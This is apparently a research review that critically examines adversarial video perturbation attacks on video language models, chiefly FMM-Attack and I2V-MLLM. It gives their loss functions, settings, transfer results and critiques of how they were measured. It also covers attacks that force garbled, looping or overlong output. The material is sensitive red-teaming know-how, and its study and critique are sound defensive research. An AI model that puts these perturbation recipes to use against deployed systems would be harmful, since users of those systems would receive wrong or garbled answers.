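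The idea is that frames with little motion are redundant. Li and colleagues used CLIP to compare frames and found that frames with more optical flow resembled their neighbours less and matched the answer to the question better. Such frames should therefore contain information the model cannot recover from the frames around them. But the published procedure appears to rescale the movements within each frame before averaging them. If so, the ranking depends more on how widely motion spreads across the picture than on how fast things move.

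The attack then looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimise λ₁ · ‖M·δ‖₂,₁ − λ₂ · ℓ_video − λ₃ · ℓ_LLM

ℓ_video = average of ( f(X) − f(X + M·δ) )² over all the video features

ℓ_LLM = average of ( h(Q, X) − h(Q, X + M·δ) )² over the last hidden state

X is the clean video, Q is the question and f(X) is the video features. M is a mask that is 1 throughout the chosen frames and 0 in the rest. The last hidden state, h, is the set of vectors from which the language model computes its next word. Because both losses have a minus sign, minimising the expression pushes the features and the hidden state away from their clean values. The clean run is the reference, so the attacker does not need to know the correct answer.

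The first term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the lengths of the frames' perturbations, where a perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If two frames have perturbations of length 3 and 4, the penalty is 7. A single frame with a perturbation of length 5 has the same total of squared changes, 25, but a penalty of only 5. The term therefore favours concentrating the change in fewer frames, even among those the mask allows.

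Li and colleagues set the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ to 2, 1 and 3, and ran PGD for 1,000 steps of size 1 with ε at 16. Their published algorithm omits the small random start that such losses need, so the code presumably adds one or benefits from rounding errors. (A targeted version pulls the features towards those of another video instead.)

### Accuracy under attack and with a blank screen

The table gives accuracy on two datasets as judged by GPT-3.5 and, after the slash, by GPT-4. Besides random noise, Li and colleagues included all-black and all-white videos. These controls show how often a model answers correctly without useful visual information.

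| Video | Video-ChatGPT, ActivityNet | Video-ChatGPT, MSVD-QA | VideoChat, ActivityNet | VideoChat, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Random noise | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.54 |
| All black | 0.30 / 0.17 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.26 |
| All white | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
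| FMM-Attack | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

On ActivityNet, FMM-Attack lowers Video-ChatGPT's accuracy, as judged by GPT-3.5, from 0.50 to 0.20. Black frames alone lower it to 0.30, so two-thirds of the drop is no more than losing the picture would cause. Without a picture, the model can still guess some answers from the wording of the question, and an attack that only hid the video would leave those guesses intact. Accuracy under FMM-Attack is lower than under both blank-screen controls in every column, so the attack must also spoil answers that the model would have guessed correctly.

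The attack's advantage over a blank screen is proportionally larger on VideoChat than on Video-ChatGPT. On VideoChat it changed each colour value by an average of 2, compared with 8 for both the random noise and the attack on Video-ChatGPT. The gradients clearly matter here, since noise four times as large did far less harm.

The measurements are noisy, however. Random noise raised VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet from 0.35 to 0.47, and it is hard to see why noise would help. Li and colleagues do not give the number of questions, but every accuracy and average score they report for MSVD-QA is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 questions. With that many questions, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The gap between FMM-Attack and black frames on Video-ChatGPT would then be five questions when GPT-3.5 grades the answers and three when GPT-4 does.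 On VideoChat, the gap would be thirteen and seven questions, respectively.

Measures based on shared words are not useful for judging VideoChat's answers. On MSVD-QA, the model's CIDEr score, which should fall when answers get worse, rose from 0.12 on clean videos to 0.26 under attack.

The results also depend heavily on the weights. With λ₂ and λ₃ both at 1, Video-ChatGPT's BLEU score on ActivityNet was 0.213, slightly higher than the 0.203 for clean videos. Raising λ₃ to 3 lowered the score to 0.023, but raising it to 4 brought it back up to 0.171. Li and colleagues chose 3, apparently using the same questions they used to evaluate the attack, which tends to make the attack look more effective than it is. In their main comparison, supposedly with the same weights, the BLEU score is 0.134 instead of 0.023, and they do not explain the difference.

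### Moving frames against random frames

All the results above used a sparsity of zero, which let the attack change every frame. The flow mask therefore excluded nothing and did not contribute to the drop from 0.50 to 0.20. To test the mask, Li and colleagues limited the attack to some of the frames and compared three ways of choosing them. The table gives GPT-3.5's average score for Video-ChatGPT's answers on ActivityNet, where a lower score means a stronger attack. For comparison, the score was 3.20 on clean videos, 3.10 with random noise, 2.50 with black frames and 1.64 when the attack could change every frame.

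| Share of frames perturbed | Consecutive frames | Random frames | Frames with most flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 2.45 | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| 40% | 2.64 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| 20% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.75 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the flow mask consistently outperforms the alternatives. It has the lowest score in every row, but it never leads random frames by more than 0.03 on a scale that runs up to 5, which is not a meaningful lead given the noise in the other results. GPT-4's scores are similar, with leads of 0.01 to 0.04. The mask does better when CLIP measures the similarity between the model's answer and the reference answer, especially when few frames are perturbed. But on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, random frames beat the mask at both 80 and 20 per cent.

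Video-ChatGPT averages its features over time, which gives a frame full of motion the same weight as a still one. This may explain why the choice of frames matters so little. A model may also sample frames other than those the mask selects.

The number of frames the attack can change matters much more. Li and colleagues say that perturbing fewer than 20 per cent of frames is enough to produce garbled or wrong answers, but the smallest share they report testing is 20 per cent. At that share, the score falls only from 3.20 to 2.75, which is less than a third of the fall when every frame is perturbed and smaller than the fall caused by a black screen. Measured by GPT-4's scores instead, the sparse attack has just under half of the full effect. A few perturbed frames may well spoil individual answers, but the large drops in accuracy come from perturbing the whole video.

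### What garbled answers look like

In the examples Li and colleagues show, the attacked Video-ChatGPT produces strings such as "666666" or "6.6.6.6.6.6.6". Other attacked videos lead to fluent but wrong answers. VideoChat's garbled answers look different, and the paper counts replies that begin "It's not clear..." among them. Such replies are coherent and would be sensible if the features were unusable, so the garbled category includes both nonsense and replies close to an honest refusal.

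Noise, black frames and white frames did not garble the output, so missing information alone is not enough to cause garbling. The perturbed features probably lie outside anything the language model received in training, whereas those of a black screen may not.

Li and colleagues trace garbled answers to the video features. They attacked Video-ChatGPT with different losses, and the loss on the video features produced more garbled answers than the loss on the language model's hidden states. They also plotted the features of the attacked videos. When the attack targeted the video features, the videos with garbled answers formed a separate cluster in both the video features and the hidden states. When the attack targeted the hidden states, the videos with garbled answers barely formed a cluster there and formed none in the video features. Li and colleagues call this asymmetric transmission and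 take it as a sign that the two parts of the model are poorly aligned.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the architecture. The language model takes video features as input, so a large change in them is likely to show up in its hidden states, but the hidden states do not affect the features. An attack on the hidden states also has to change the pixels and the video features, but it can use small changes to which the language model is sensitive, and these need not form a visible cluster. The attack on the video features optimizes for any large change in them. The plots therefore fit the claim that damage passes from vision to language, but they would probably look similar in a well-aligned model.

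Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the link between garbling and the video loss. Used alone, the video loss lowered Video-ChatGPT's BLEU score only from 0.203 to 0.198, while the loss on the hidden state lowered it to 0.104. A row of sixes shares no words with a reference answer, so the BLEU score should have fallen much further if the video loss had garbled a large share of the answers.

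### Why a model might start repeating itself

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of the same researchers, ran the closest later test of the video-feature explanation in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples*. They tried to waste computing time by making video language models produce the longest possible answers. They tested several losses separately on VideoChat-2, with ε at 8. Captions for clean MSVD videos averaged 14 tokens, and random noise made almost no difference.

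The strongest single loss made the language model less certain of each next word in its output, and it raised the average to 120 tokens. A loss that makes the features of different frames less alike raised the average to 92, and a similar loss on the hidden states of the generated words raised it to 48. Directly suppressing the token that ends an answer gave only 28. The order was the same on a second dataset. The middle two results agree with Li and colleagues, since disturbing the visual features did more than disturbing the language model's internal state, but the loss on the model's output did more than either.

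Long answers are not necessarily garbled, though. Gao and colleagues also checked the captions for objects that were not in the video, and the share of such objects rose from 28 to 37 per cent. A caption has to be readable to contain that kind of error. Their results are therefore better evidence about what makes a model give long answers than about what makes it write sixes.

The effect of the uncertainty loss fits an explanation from research on text-only language models. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repetition as a fallback for a model that cannot find a plausible continuation, because text it has already produced is at least plausible in context. Repetition also tends to reinforce itself. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites earlier work in which the probability of repeating a sequence rose with each repetition. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) observed this process in models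 that write out long chains of reasoning. As repeated text fills the recent context, the model attends to it more, which makes the same tokens even more likely. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), neurons in the middle layers seem to detect repeated patterns, and neurons in higher layers seem to strengthen the copying.

On this account, the perturbed video features trigger the failure, and the language model's own tendency to repeat itself produces the row of sixes. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, but it attributes much of the garbling to the language model. It also suggests that garbling could be partly an effect of small model size. *Repetitions are not all alike* notes that smaller models repeat themselves more, while larger and more thoroughly trained ones tend to invent things instead. Li and colleagues attacked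 models with seven billion parameters. In a stronger model, the same perturbation might lead to a fluent false answer, which a user would find harder to notice. The main weakness of this account is that a black screen should also leave a model uncertain about the video, but it did not cause garbling.

Experiments on image-and-text models show that an attacker can also produce loops by targeting the language model's hidden states. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *LingoLoop Attack* that these states are smaller and vary less when a model is stuck in a loop. Their white-box attack therefore shrinks the states and suppresses the token that ends the answer. With the usual length limit relaxed, it produced outputs up to 367 times as long as normal. The corresponding loss in FMM-Attack pushes the hidden state away from its clean value without specifying a direction. It may have garbled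 fewer answers for that reason, rather than because garbling has to begin in the visual features.

Attacks on shared encoders showed that damaging the encoder's output is enough to cause wrong answers. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that such damage misleads image-and-text models even when the question changes.

It is less clear whether the language model simply passes such damage on. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed 200 images to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B output "A coconut." They tracked the rank of "coconut" among all the words the model could produce. Where the visual features enter the language model, the perturbation raised the word by 5,724 places for images on which the attack worked and by 3,619 for images on which it failed. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than for the clean image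 where the attack worked, but 1,580 places lower where it failed.

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images to a similar degree and that the language model amplifies the corruption in some and suppresses it in others. Their figures support the suppression but not the amplification, since the gain shrank in both groups. They also report that in one test the word had the same rank, 3,488, for all 200 images, clean and perturbed. Different images should produce different ranks, so that measurement probably did not depend on the image. The study covers one model and one target phrase, and its evidence is correlational. Still, a language model that is robust to some corrupted inputs but not others would help explain why FMM-Attack garbles some answers and leaves others fluent but wrong.

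Recent video models may be harder to push into runaway output with small perturbations. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a single pattern to make Qwen3-VL-4B repeat a set text for any driving video. The questions called for a yes or no, and answers to unmodified videos averaged 2 tokens. The average stayed at 2 when the pattern was limited to small changes, but rose to 173 when it was a visible patch of 96 by 96 pixels. Making one pattern work on all videos is harder than making a new perturbation for each, so this result does not show that FMM-Attack would fail on the same model. Tang and colleagues also adapted an older attack that uses small perturbations to lengthen image descriptions, and it barely lengthened the answers. But on several tests its results were almost identical to those of random noise, which may mean that the adaptation did not work as intended.

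### From Video-ChatGPT to VideoChat

In their only transfer test, Li and colleagues computed perturbations on Video-ChatGPT and gave the perturbed ActivityNet videos to VideoChat without using its gradients. VideoChat's accuracy, as judged by GPT-3.5, fell from 0.35 to 0.08, and some of its answers were garbled. The white-box attack on VideoChat had lowered accuracy to 0.06, so the transferred perturbations achieved 93 per cent of the white-box drop. With GPT-4 as judge, they achieved 82 per cent.

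That would be remarkable for two models that share neither an encoder nor a projector. The transferred perturbation also did more harm than a black screen, which left VideoChat with an accuracy of 0.16. However, the transfer results may have been mixed up with those of the white-box attack on VideoChat, or the transfer test may have used different settings that the paper does not describe. The perturbations computed on Video-ChatGPT changed each colour value by an average of 8 in the main experiment, but the transfer result lists an average of 2, the same as for the white-box attack on VideoChat. The BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr scores of the two attacks on VideoChat are also nearly identical.

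Other experiments found much weaker transfer. When Gao and colleagues tried their perturbations on a second video model, they lengthened its MSVD captions by 7 to 39 per cent as much as a white-box attack on that model did. Huang and colleagues later tested how well FMM-Attack transferred between four video language models, using fewer steps and perturbing only 30 per cent of the frames. On MSVD-QA, the attack overturned 8 to 21 per cent of the target model's correct answers.

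## Using an image-and-text model as the surrogate

In the larger transfer tests, perturbations that FMM-Attack computed on one video language model had little effect on another. In *Image-based Multimodal Models as Intruders*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the surrogate, because a perturbation made on a video model can overfit to that model's video features. They also criticise FMM-Attack for leaving many frames unchanged, and I2V, which attacks the features of individual frames and transfers better, for ignoring text. Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, uses an image-and-text model as the surrogate, BLIP-2 in most experiments. A revised version of the paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026.

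### From key frames to a perturbed video

The attack first cuts the video into K clips of about equal length and takes the opening frame of each as a key frame. K is 30 per cent of the number of frames, so a 300-frame video has 90 key frames, one for every three or four frames. PGD then perturbs the key frames together, from a random start, to make this sum as small as possible:

L = λ₁ · L_encoder + λ₂ · (L_Q-Former + L_caption)

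L_encoder = average of cos( vᵢ, v′ᵢ ) over the pooled features of the vision encoder

L_Q-Former = average of cos( qₙ, q′ₙ ) over the visual features that leave the Q-Former

L_caption = average of cos( q′ₙ, tₘ ) over all pairs of a visual feature and a text feature

A prime marks the features of the perturbed frames, t stands for text features, and both weights are 1.

To compute the encoder loss, the attack averages the output of BLIP-2's encoder over time and, separately, over space, as Video-ChatGPT does. Averaging over time gives one vector for each of the 256 image patches, and averaging over space gives one for each of the 90 key frames. The loss is the mean cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed versions of these 346 vectors.

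Because every frame contributes equally to the average over time, the gradient pushes the features of a given square in the same direction in all 90 frames. This is useful because changes that pointed in different directions from frame to frame would largely cancel and barely affect a target model that pools over time. Huang and colleagues describe these features as spatiotemporal, but shuffling the key frames would not change the loss, so the loss contains no information about motion or order.

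The Q-Former loss applies the same cosine one stage later. A Q-Former passes on only part of the encoder's output, so some changes to the encoder's features may be lost there. Lowering this cosine favours the changes that get through.

Both of these losses move the features away from their original values in any direction, but the caption loss is more specific. GPT-4o-mini combines each question about the video and its correct answer into a sentence, so "What is the man doing?" and "eat" become "The man is eating." The Q-Former converts these sentences into text features, and the attack makes the perturbed visual features less similar to them. A perturbation that made the man look like a different man eating might do well on the Q-Former loss but would do badly on the caption loss.

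After 50 steps, the attack copies each key frame's perturbation to the other frames in its clip. The attack doesn't use BLIP-2's language model, so the surrogate is in practice an image encoder and a Q-Former.

### What the losses contribute

Unlike I2V and FMM-Attack, the caption loss requires the correct answers. An attacker without them does almost as well, though. When Huang and colleagues gave the Q-Former the questions alone instead of the captions, average success over the four target models fell from 49 to 48 per cent. In this test, the attacker still knew which questions the models would face.

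The balance between the losses also matters little. Huang and colleagues varied the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ from 1:5 to 5:1, and average success stayed between 46.44 and 48.61 per cent. These rates are below the main results, probably because the tests used 10 per cent of the frames as key frames. They report that the encoder loss works satisfactorily alone, as do the two Q-Former losses without it, but that combining them works better.

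The losses probably push the pixels in much the same direction, because the Q-Former takes the encoder's features as input, and badly distorted features will usually distort its output too. That weakens Huang and colleagues' preferred explanation that I2V-MLLM beats I2V because it includes the interaction between image and text. The two attacks also differ in the surrogate's encoder and in the features they disturb. Running I2V's loss on BLIP-2's encoder would separate these causes. The closest thing to that test is I2V-MLLM with the encoder loss alone, which already worked.

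### The comparison on four video models

The targets were Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, each with a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Vicuna. Besides I2V-MLLM, Huang and colleagues tested FMM-Attack, I2V computed on CLIP, and Vanilla, a variant of FMM-Attack that drops the optical-flow mask and perturbs all the frames the surrogate samples. Every attack ran for 50 steps with ε set to 16.

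In the AAAI version, I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2 as the surrogate has an average success rate of 57.98 per cent on MSVD-QA, compared with 35.80 per cent for I2V. FMM-Attack averages about 15 to 17 per cent, depending on which video model is the surrogate, and that average includes its white-box result. In the earlier version, the rates were 55.48 per cent for I2V-MLLM and 27.55 per cent for I2V, so I2V-MLLM's lead fell from about 28 percentage points to 22.

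The table shows the earlier version's results on MSVD-QA for each target. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on the perturbed videos, both in per cent. The figures for transfer between video models are averages over the three possible surrogates.

| Attack | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 60.9 | – / 49.0 | – / 60.2 | – / 53.8 |
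| FMM-Attack, white-box | 16.0 / 57.4 | 20.5 / 47.8 | 14.6 / 59.9 | 27.9 / 48.4 |
| FMM-Attack, from other video models | 8.7 / 61.3 | 16.8 / 50.4 | 13.5 / 60.4 | 21.2 / 53.6 |
| Vanilla, white-box | 52.5 / 33.2 | 36.9 / 38.1 | 35.0 / 45.0 | 64.0 / 23.9 |
| Vanilla, from other video models | 9.9 / 60.3 | 22.4 / 46.7 | 13.9 / 59.8 | 23.0 / 51.9 |
| I2V, from CLIP | 25.2 / 51.5 | 27.4 / 43.6 | 27.1 / 49.6 | 30.5 / 46.5 |
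| I2V-MLLM, from BLIP-2 | 43.4 / 38.7 | 40.5 / 33.8 | 63.1 / 26.1 | 74.9 / 17.1 |

I2V-MLLM does better than white-box Vanilla on three of the four targets, but Vanilla is a poor white-box attack. Someone with full access to a model can also run any black-box attack on it, so a good white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one.

FMM-Attack does even worse. In its own paper, it cut VideoChat's accuracy on MSVD-QA from 70 to 12 per cent. In Huang and colleagues' test, with the same access to the same model, it cut accuracy only from 60.2 to 59.9 per cent. The original attack ran for 1,000 steps and could change every frame, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed it 50 steps and 30 per cent of the frames. They gave all the attacks the same step settings for fairness, but an attack designed for 1,000 steps may need most of them. The 15 to 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence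 of how well FMM-Attack transfers at full strength.

Results on a second set of questions, MSRVTT-QA, are similar. I2V-MLLM lowered accuracy from 39.6 to 28.4 per cent on Chat-UniVi, from 29.2 to 19.3 on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 38.9 to 18.7 on VideoChat and from 31.4 to 10.7 on Video-LLaMA. Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 58.26 per cent in the abstract of the AAAI version, but the results in that paper average 60.76. The results in the earlier version average 58.26, so the abstract probably still has the old number.

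### The floor in the success rate

In the row for transferred FMM-Attack, success rates are 9 to 21 per cent, but accuracies are nearly the same as on clean videos. The slight rise in LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy under attack, mentioned earlier, is typical. Across the twelve pairs of different video models on MSVD-QA, accuracy rose in eight and never fell by more than half a point. On MSRVTT-QA, it rose in all twelve, with success rates as high as 32.50 per cent. Even under the white-box attack on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had a success rate of 28.62 per cent on that dataset, accuracy rose from 29.17 to 29.90.

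A slight disturbance of the video evidently changes some of a model's answers. Some might change even without one, if the model picks its words partly at random or the judge grades inconsistently. Running the models twice on the clean videos would measure this random variation. A row for random noise, which these comparisons lack, would measure the effect of a slight disturbance.

Transferred FMM-Attack did no net damage, so its results can stand in for the missing row. By that estimate, the floor for the success rate on MSVD-QA is about 9 per cent for Chat-UniVi, 17 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 14 for VideoChat and 21 for Video-LLaMA. On MSRVTT-QA, it is about 13, 26, 9 and 32 per cent. Video-LLaMA has the highest success rates in the table partly because its answers change most easily. On MSRVTT-QA, a success rate of 30 per cent would mean real damage to VideoChat but almost none to Video-LLaMA.

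The results for I2V-MLLM are far above this floor. Its perturbations reduced Video-LLaMA's accuracy on MSVD-QA from 53.81 to 17.07 per cent. If success rate and accuracy were measured on the same questions, the model lost about 40 points through answers that became wrong and regained less than 4 through answers that became right. With perturbations generated by FMM-Attack on VideoChat, Video-LLaMA lost 11 points and gained 11.

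I2V-MLLM's lead over I2V also looks larger when measured by the drop in accuracy than by success rate. I2V lowered the accuracy of the four models by 5 to 11 points, and I2V-MLLM lowered it by 15 to 37, which is 2.4 to 5 times as much, depending on the model. On MSRVTT-QA, most of I2V's average success rate of 30.17 per cent would occur without the attack. I2V lowered accuracy there by 5.1 points for Chat-UniVi, 2.2 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 1.3 for Video-LLaMA and 0.3 for VideoChat.

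### How black-box the test is

I2V-MLLM works best on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two targets that contain the parts of BLIP-2 the attack uses to compute the perturbation. In their installation instructions for VideoChat, Li and colleagues tell users to download BLIP-2's weight files for the vision encoder and the Q-Former.

Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video have CLIP-type encoders and no Q-Former. Splitting the averages accordingly gives a different picture from the headline figure:

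| I2V-MLLM from BLIP-2, average success rate | VideoChat and Video-LLaMA (contain BLIP-2's parts) | Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video (do not) |
|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| MSRVTT-QA | 70.7% | 45.9% |

On VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the attack that Huang and colleagues call black-box is thus effectively gray-box. The 42 per cent figure is the better estimate for an attacker who has guessed the wrong encoder. The attack still transfers in that case, lowering accuracy by 22 points on Chat-UniVi and 15 on LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Even here, BLIP-2's encoder may share some weaknesses with the targets' CLIP encoders, because the EVA network it derives from was trained partly to predict CLIP's features for hidden parts of images.

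Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with two other surrogates, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The average success rate on MSVD-QA was 49.63 per cent with InstructBLIP and 51.38 per cent with MiniGPT-4, against 55.48 per cent with BLIP-2 in the same version of the paper. They take this consistency as a sign that the method is reliable. But InstructBLIP is BLIP-2 further trained on instructions, and MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's vision encoder and Q-Former. All three surrogates are therefore related to the targets in the same way, and all three did much better on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA than on the other two targets. A surrogate with an unrelated encoder, such as a SigLIP-based one, would have been more informative.

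Shared parts do not guarantee transfer, however. Vanilla perturbations computed on Video-LLaMA succeeded against VideoChat only 14.40 per cent of the time, which is about the floor, even though both models use parts of BLIP-2 and have similar language models. The same perturbations succeeded 31.82 per cent of the time against LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which has a different encoder, and lowered its accuracy from 49.0 to 41.0. VideoChat may sample different frames from Video-LLaMA and so receive few of the perturbed ones. That cannot be the only reason, because in the opposite direction, from VideoChat to Video-LLaMA, copying the perturbation to the frames in between raised the success rate only from 19.81 to 27.98 per cent. VideoChat's temporal module may also turn the gradient away from directions that work on plain BLIP-2 features.

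I2V is a second counterexample to the idea that using the target's encoder is enough. Huang and colleagues computed its perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder type that Jin and colleagues used in Chat-UniVi, so the two encoders are probably the same. On MSRVTT-QA, I2V was most effective against Chat-UniVi, but on MSVD-QA it lowered VideoChat's accuracy by 10.7 points and Chat-UniVi's by only 9.4. I2V-MLLM lowered Chat-UniVi's accuracy more than twice as much as I2V did, even though its perturbations were computed on an encoder that Chat-UniVi does not contain. I2V may have been weaker because it was designed to attack a middle layer, and later layers can undo some of the change. TVA, which attacked the features of the target's own encoder, succeeded much more often, though on other models and questions.

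Huang and colleagues also added momentum to the optimiser in I2V-MLLM, which raised average success on MSVD-QA from 55.48 to 59.76 per cent. The whole gain came from the two models without BLIP-2's parts. Success rose from 43.39 to 48.39 per cent on Chat-UniVi and from 40.54 to 54.71 per cent on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, but fell by about a percentage point on each of the other two models. Researchers use momentum because it averages out gradient directions that change from step to step, which are often specific to the surrogate. This helps most when the target differs from the surrogate. With momentum, success on the two unrelated targets averages 51.6 per cent, which is the paper's best evidence that a perturbation can transfer from one encoder to another.

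A related technique, Nesterov acceleration, computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current position. It raised the overall average further, to 60.67 per cent, with its largest gains on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 40.54 to 49.36, and on Video-LLaMA, from 74.91 to 83.08. It also raised I2V's average from 27.55 to 34.67 per cent, so a better optimiser closes part of the gap between I2V and plain I2V-MLLM. (The paper compares the 34.67 with 30.17, but that is I2V's average on the other dataset.)

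Huang and colleagues say that neither technique significantly helps attacks computed on video models. That is mostly true, but momentum raised Vanilla's success rate from 31.82 to 43.06 per cent when transferring from Video-LLaMA to LLaVA-NeXT-Video. This is higher than I2V-MLLM's rate on the same target without momentum, so a video model can be a good surrogate for some targets.

### Why correlated features prove little

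To explain the transfer, Huang and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features in BLIP-2 and each of the four targets as the number of attack steps grew. In BLIP-2, the similarity fell with more steps. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between BLIP-2's curve and each target's. All the correlations were above 0.90, and they describe those for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA as "exactly 1". They conclude that disturbing BLIP-2's features effectively disturbs the targets' features, and that a higher correlation means better transfer.

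Wei and colleagues had used the same argument for I2V, and it has the same flaw here, because a correlation ignores how far the cosines fall. If the cosine at five successive checks is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the surrogate, and 1.00, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.94 in the target, the correlation is 0.93, even though the attack has changed the surrogate's features a lot and the target's very little.

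The perfect correlations also have a simpler explanation. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA run the frames through BLIP-2's own weights, so their features should follow BLIP-2's closely. The link between correlation and success adds little, because it rests on four models, and the two with the highest correlations contain BLIP-2's parts. The size of the fall in each target would be better evidence, particularly in Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, and would be most useful when compared with the fall caused by random noise.

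### Smaller and larger perturbations

Huang and colleagues also measured how the attack's average success on MSVD-QA depends on the perturbation bound.

| ε, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 18.22% | 25.64% | 40.66% | 57.98% | 69.79% |

The estimated floor on this dataset, based on FMM-Attack at ε = 16, averages about 15 per cent across the four models. I2V-MLLM is barely above that at ε = 2, although such a small change may also flip fewer answers by accident. Most of the gain comes between ε = 4 and ε = 16. At ε = 8, the bound in most of the TVA experiments, the rate is about 17 points lower than at ε = 16. The averages again combine targets that contain parts of BLIP-2 with targets that don't, so a small perturbation may be less effective on an unrelated encoder than the table suggests.

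### From short answers to fuller ones

Reference answers in MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA are about one word long, and a model can answer a question wrong while still understanding most of the video. In principle, the damage should extend to descriptions and longer answers, because the encoder and Q-Former losses do not depend on any question and the language model receives the same perturbed features whatever the user asks.

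Huang and colleagues tested this on videos from ActivityNet-200, using a benchmark designed by Maaz and colleagues. The models answer questions about each video, and GPT-4o-mini scores the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The table gives the scores for correctness, detail and understanding of time, in that order. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Target | Clean | Vanilla, white-box | I2V-MLLM, from BLIP-2 |
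|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 2.02 / 2.07 / 1.75 | 1.33 / 1.44 / 1.36 | 1.37 / 1.46 / 1.18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2.38 / 2.54 / 1.97 | 2.07 / 2.25 / 1.55 | 2.10 / 2.23 / 1.55 |
| VideoChat | 1.87 / 2.06 / 1.52 | 1.08 / 1.39 / 1.26 | 1.06 / 1.41 / 1.22 |
| Video-LLaMA | 1.88 / 1.89 / 1.64 | 1.27 / 1.32 / 1.29 | 1.26 / 1.33 / 1.34 |

The transferred attack does about as much damage as the white-box one on every model. VideoChat's correctness score falls to 1.06, almost the lowest possible, but the models' clean scores were only around 2, so they had little room to fall. The attack removed 93 per cent of the gap between the clean correctness score and the minimum on VideoChat, 70 per cent on Video-LLaMA, 64 per cent on Chat-UniVi and only 20 per cent on LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The models that contain BLIP-2's parts are again the most affected, but Chat-UniVi comes close to Video-LLaMA, so a shared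 encoder seems to help the attack less here than on the short questions.

Scores on temporal understanding also fell, although the attack's losses do not account for frame order. A model that cannot recognise what is in the frames will have difficulty identifying which event happened first.

Huang and colleagues also tested Vanilla perturbations computed on Video-LLaMA against LLaVA-NeXT-Video. These lowered correctness from 2.38 to 2.16, about four-fifths of the drop that I2V-MLLM caused, and were nearly as effective as I2V-MLLM on detail, context and time, though Huang and colleagues describe the disruption as minimal. Vanilla also transferred unusually well between these two models on MSVD-QA.

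## What frame sampling, temporal pooling and token compression do to a perturbation

A perturbation can change an answer only if it reaches the language model. Before that point, the video pipeline skips most of the frames and may average or drop much of what it extracts from the rest. Papers on these attacks often state that such steps dilute a perturbation, but only the effect of sampling has been tested directly on video language models. The evidence for temporal pooling is mostly arithmetic. The controlled tests of token compression against small perturbations used still images, and there are almost no measurements of how video re-encoding affects a perturbation.

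### Frames the model never reads

PGD can improve a perturbation only on the frames that the surrogate samples, because the other frames do not affect the loss and so have zero gradient. If a video surrogate samples eight frames of the 300-frame guitar clip (0, 37, 75 and so on), the attack leaves the other 292 unchanged. A target that samples the middle frame of each eighth of the clip (18, 56, 93 and so on) would receive only clean frames.

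An attacker often cannot predict which frames a target will read. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to sampling at equal intervals. Some systems discard frames that closely resemble others, and some choose the frames most relevant to the question. The second kind scores frames with a smaller model such as BLIP, so the question affects which frames are chosen, and a perturbation might too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAVALRY-V* that perturbing only some frames may fail when sampling methods differ, so their attack perturbs every frame.

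To measure how much frame sampling matters, Huang and colleagues ran FMM-Attack on Video-LLaMA with full access to the model, using questions from MSVD-QA. They varied the share of frames the attack could change and counted how many of the eight frames sampled by Video-LLaMA were perturbed.

| Share of frames the attack may change | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
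| Perturbed frames among the 8 sampled, on average | 1.35 | 2.67 | 4.02 | 5.87 | 7.36 | 8.00 |
| Attack success rate | 23.12% | 28.45% | 34.31% | 41.02% | 58.37% | 64.14% |

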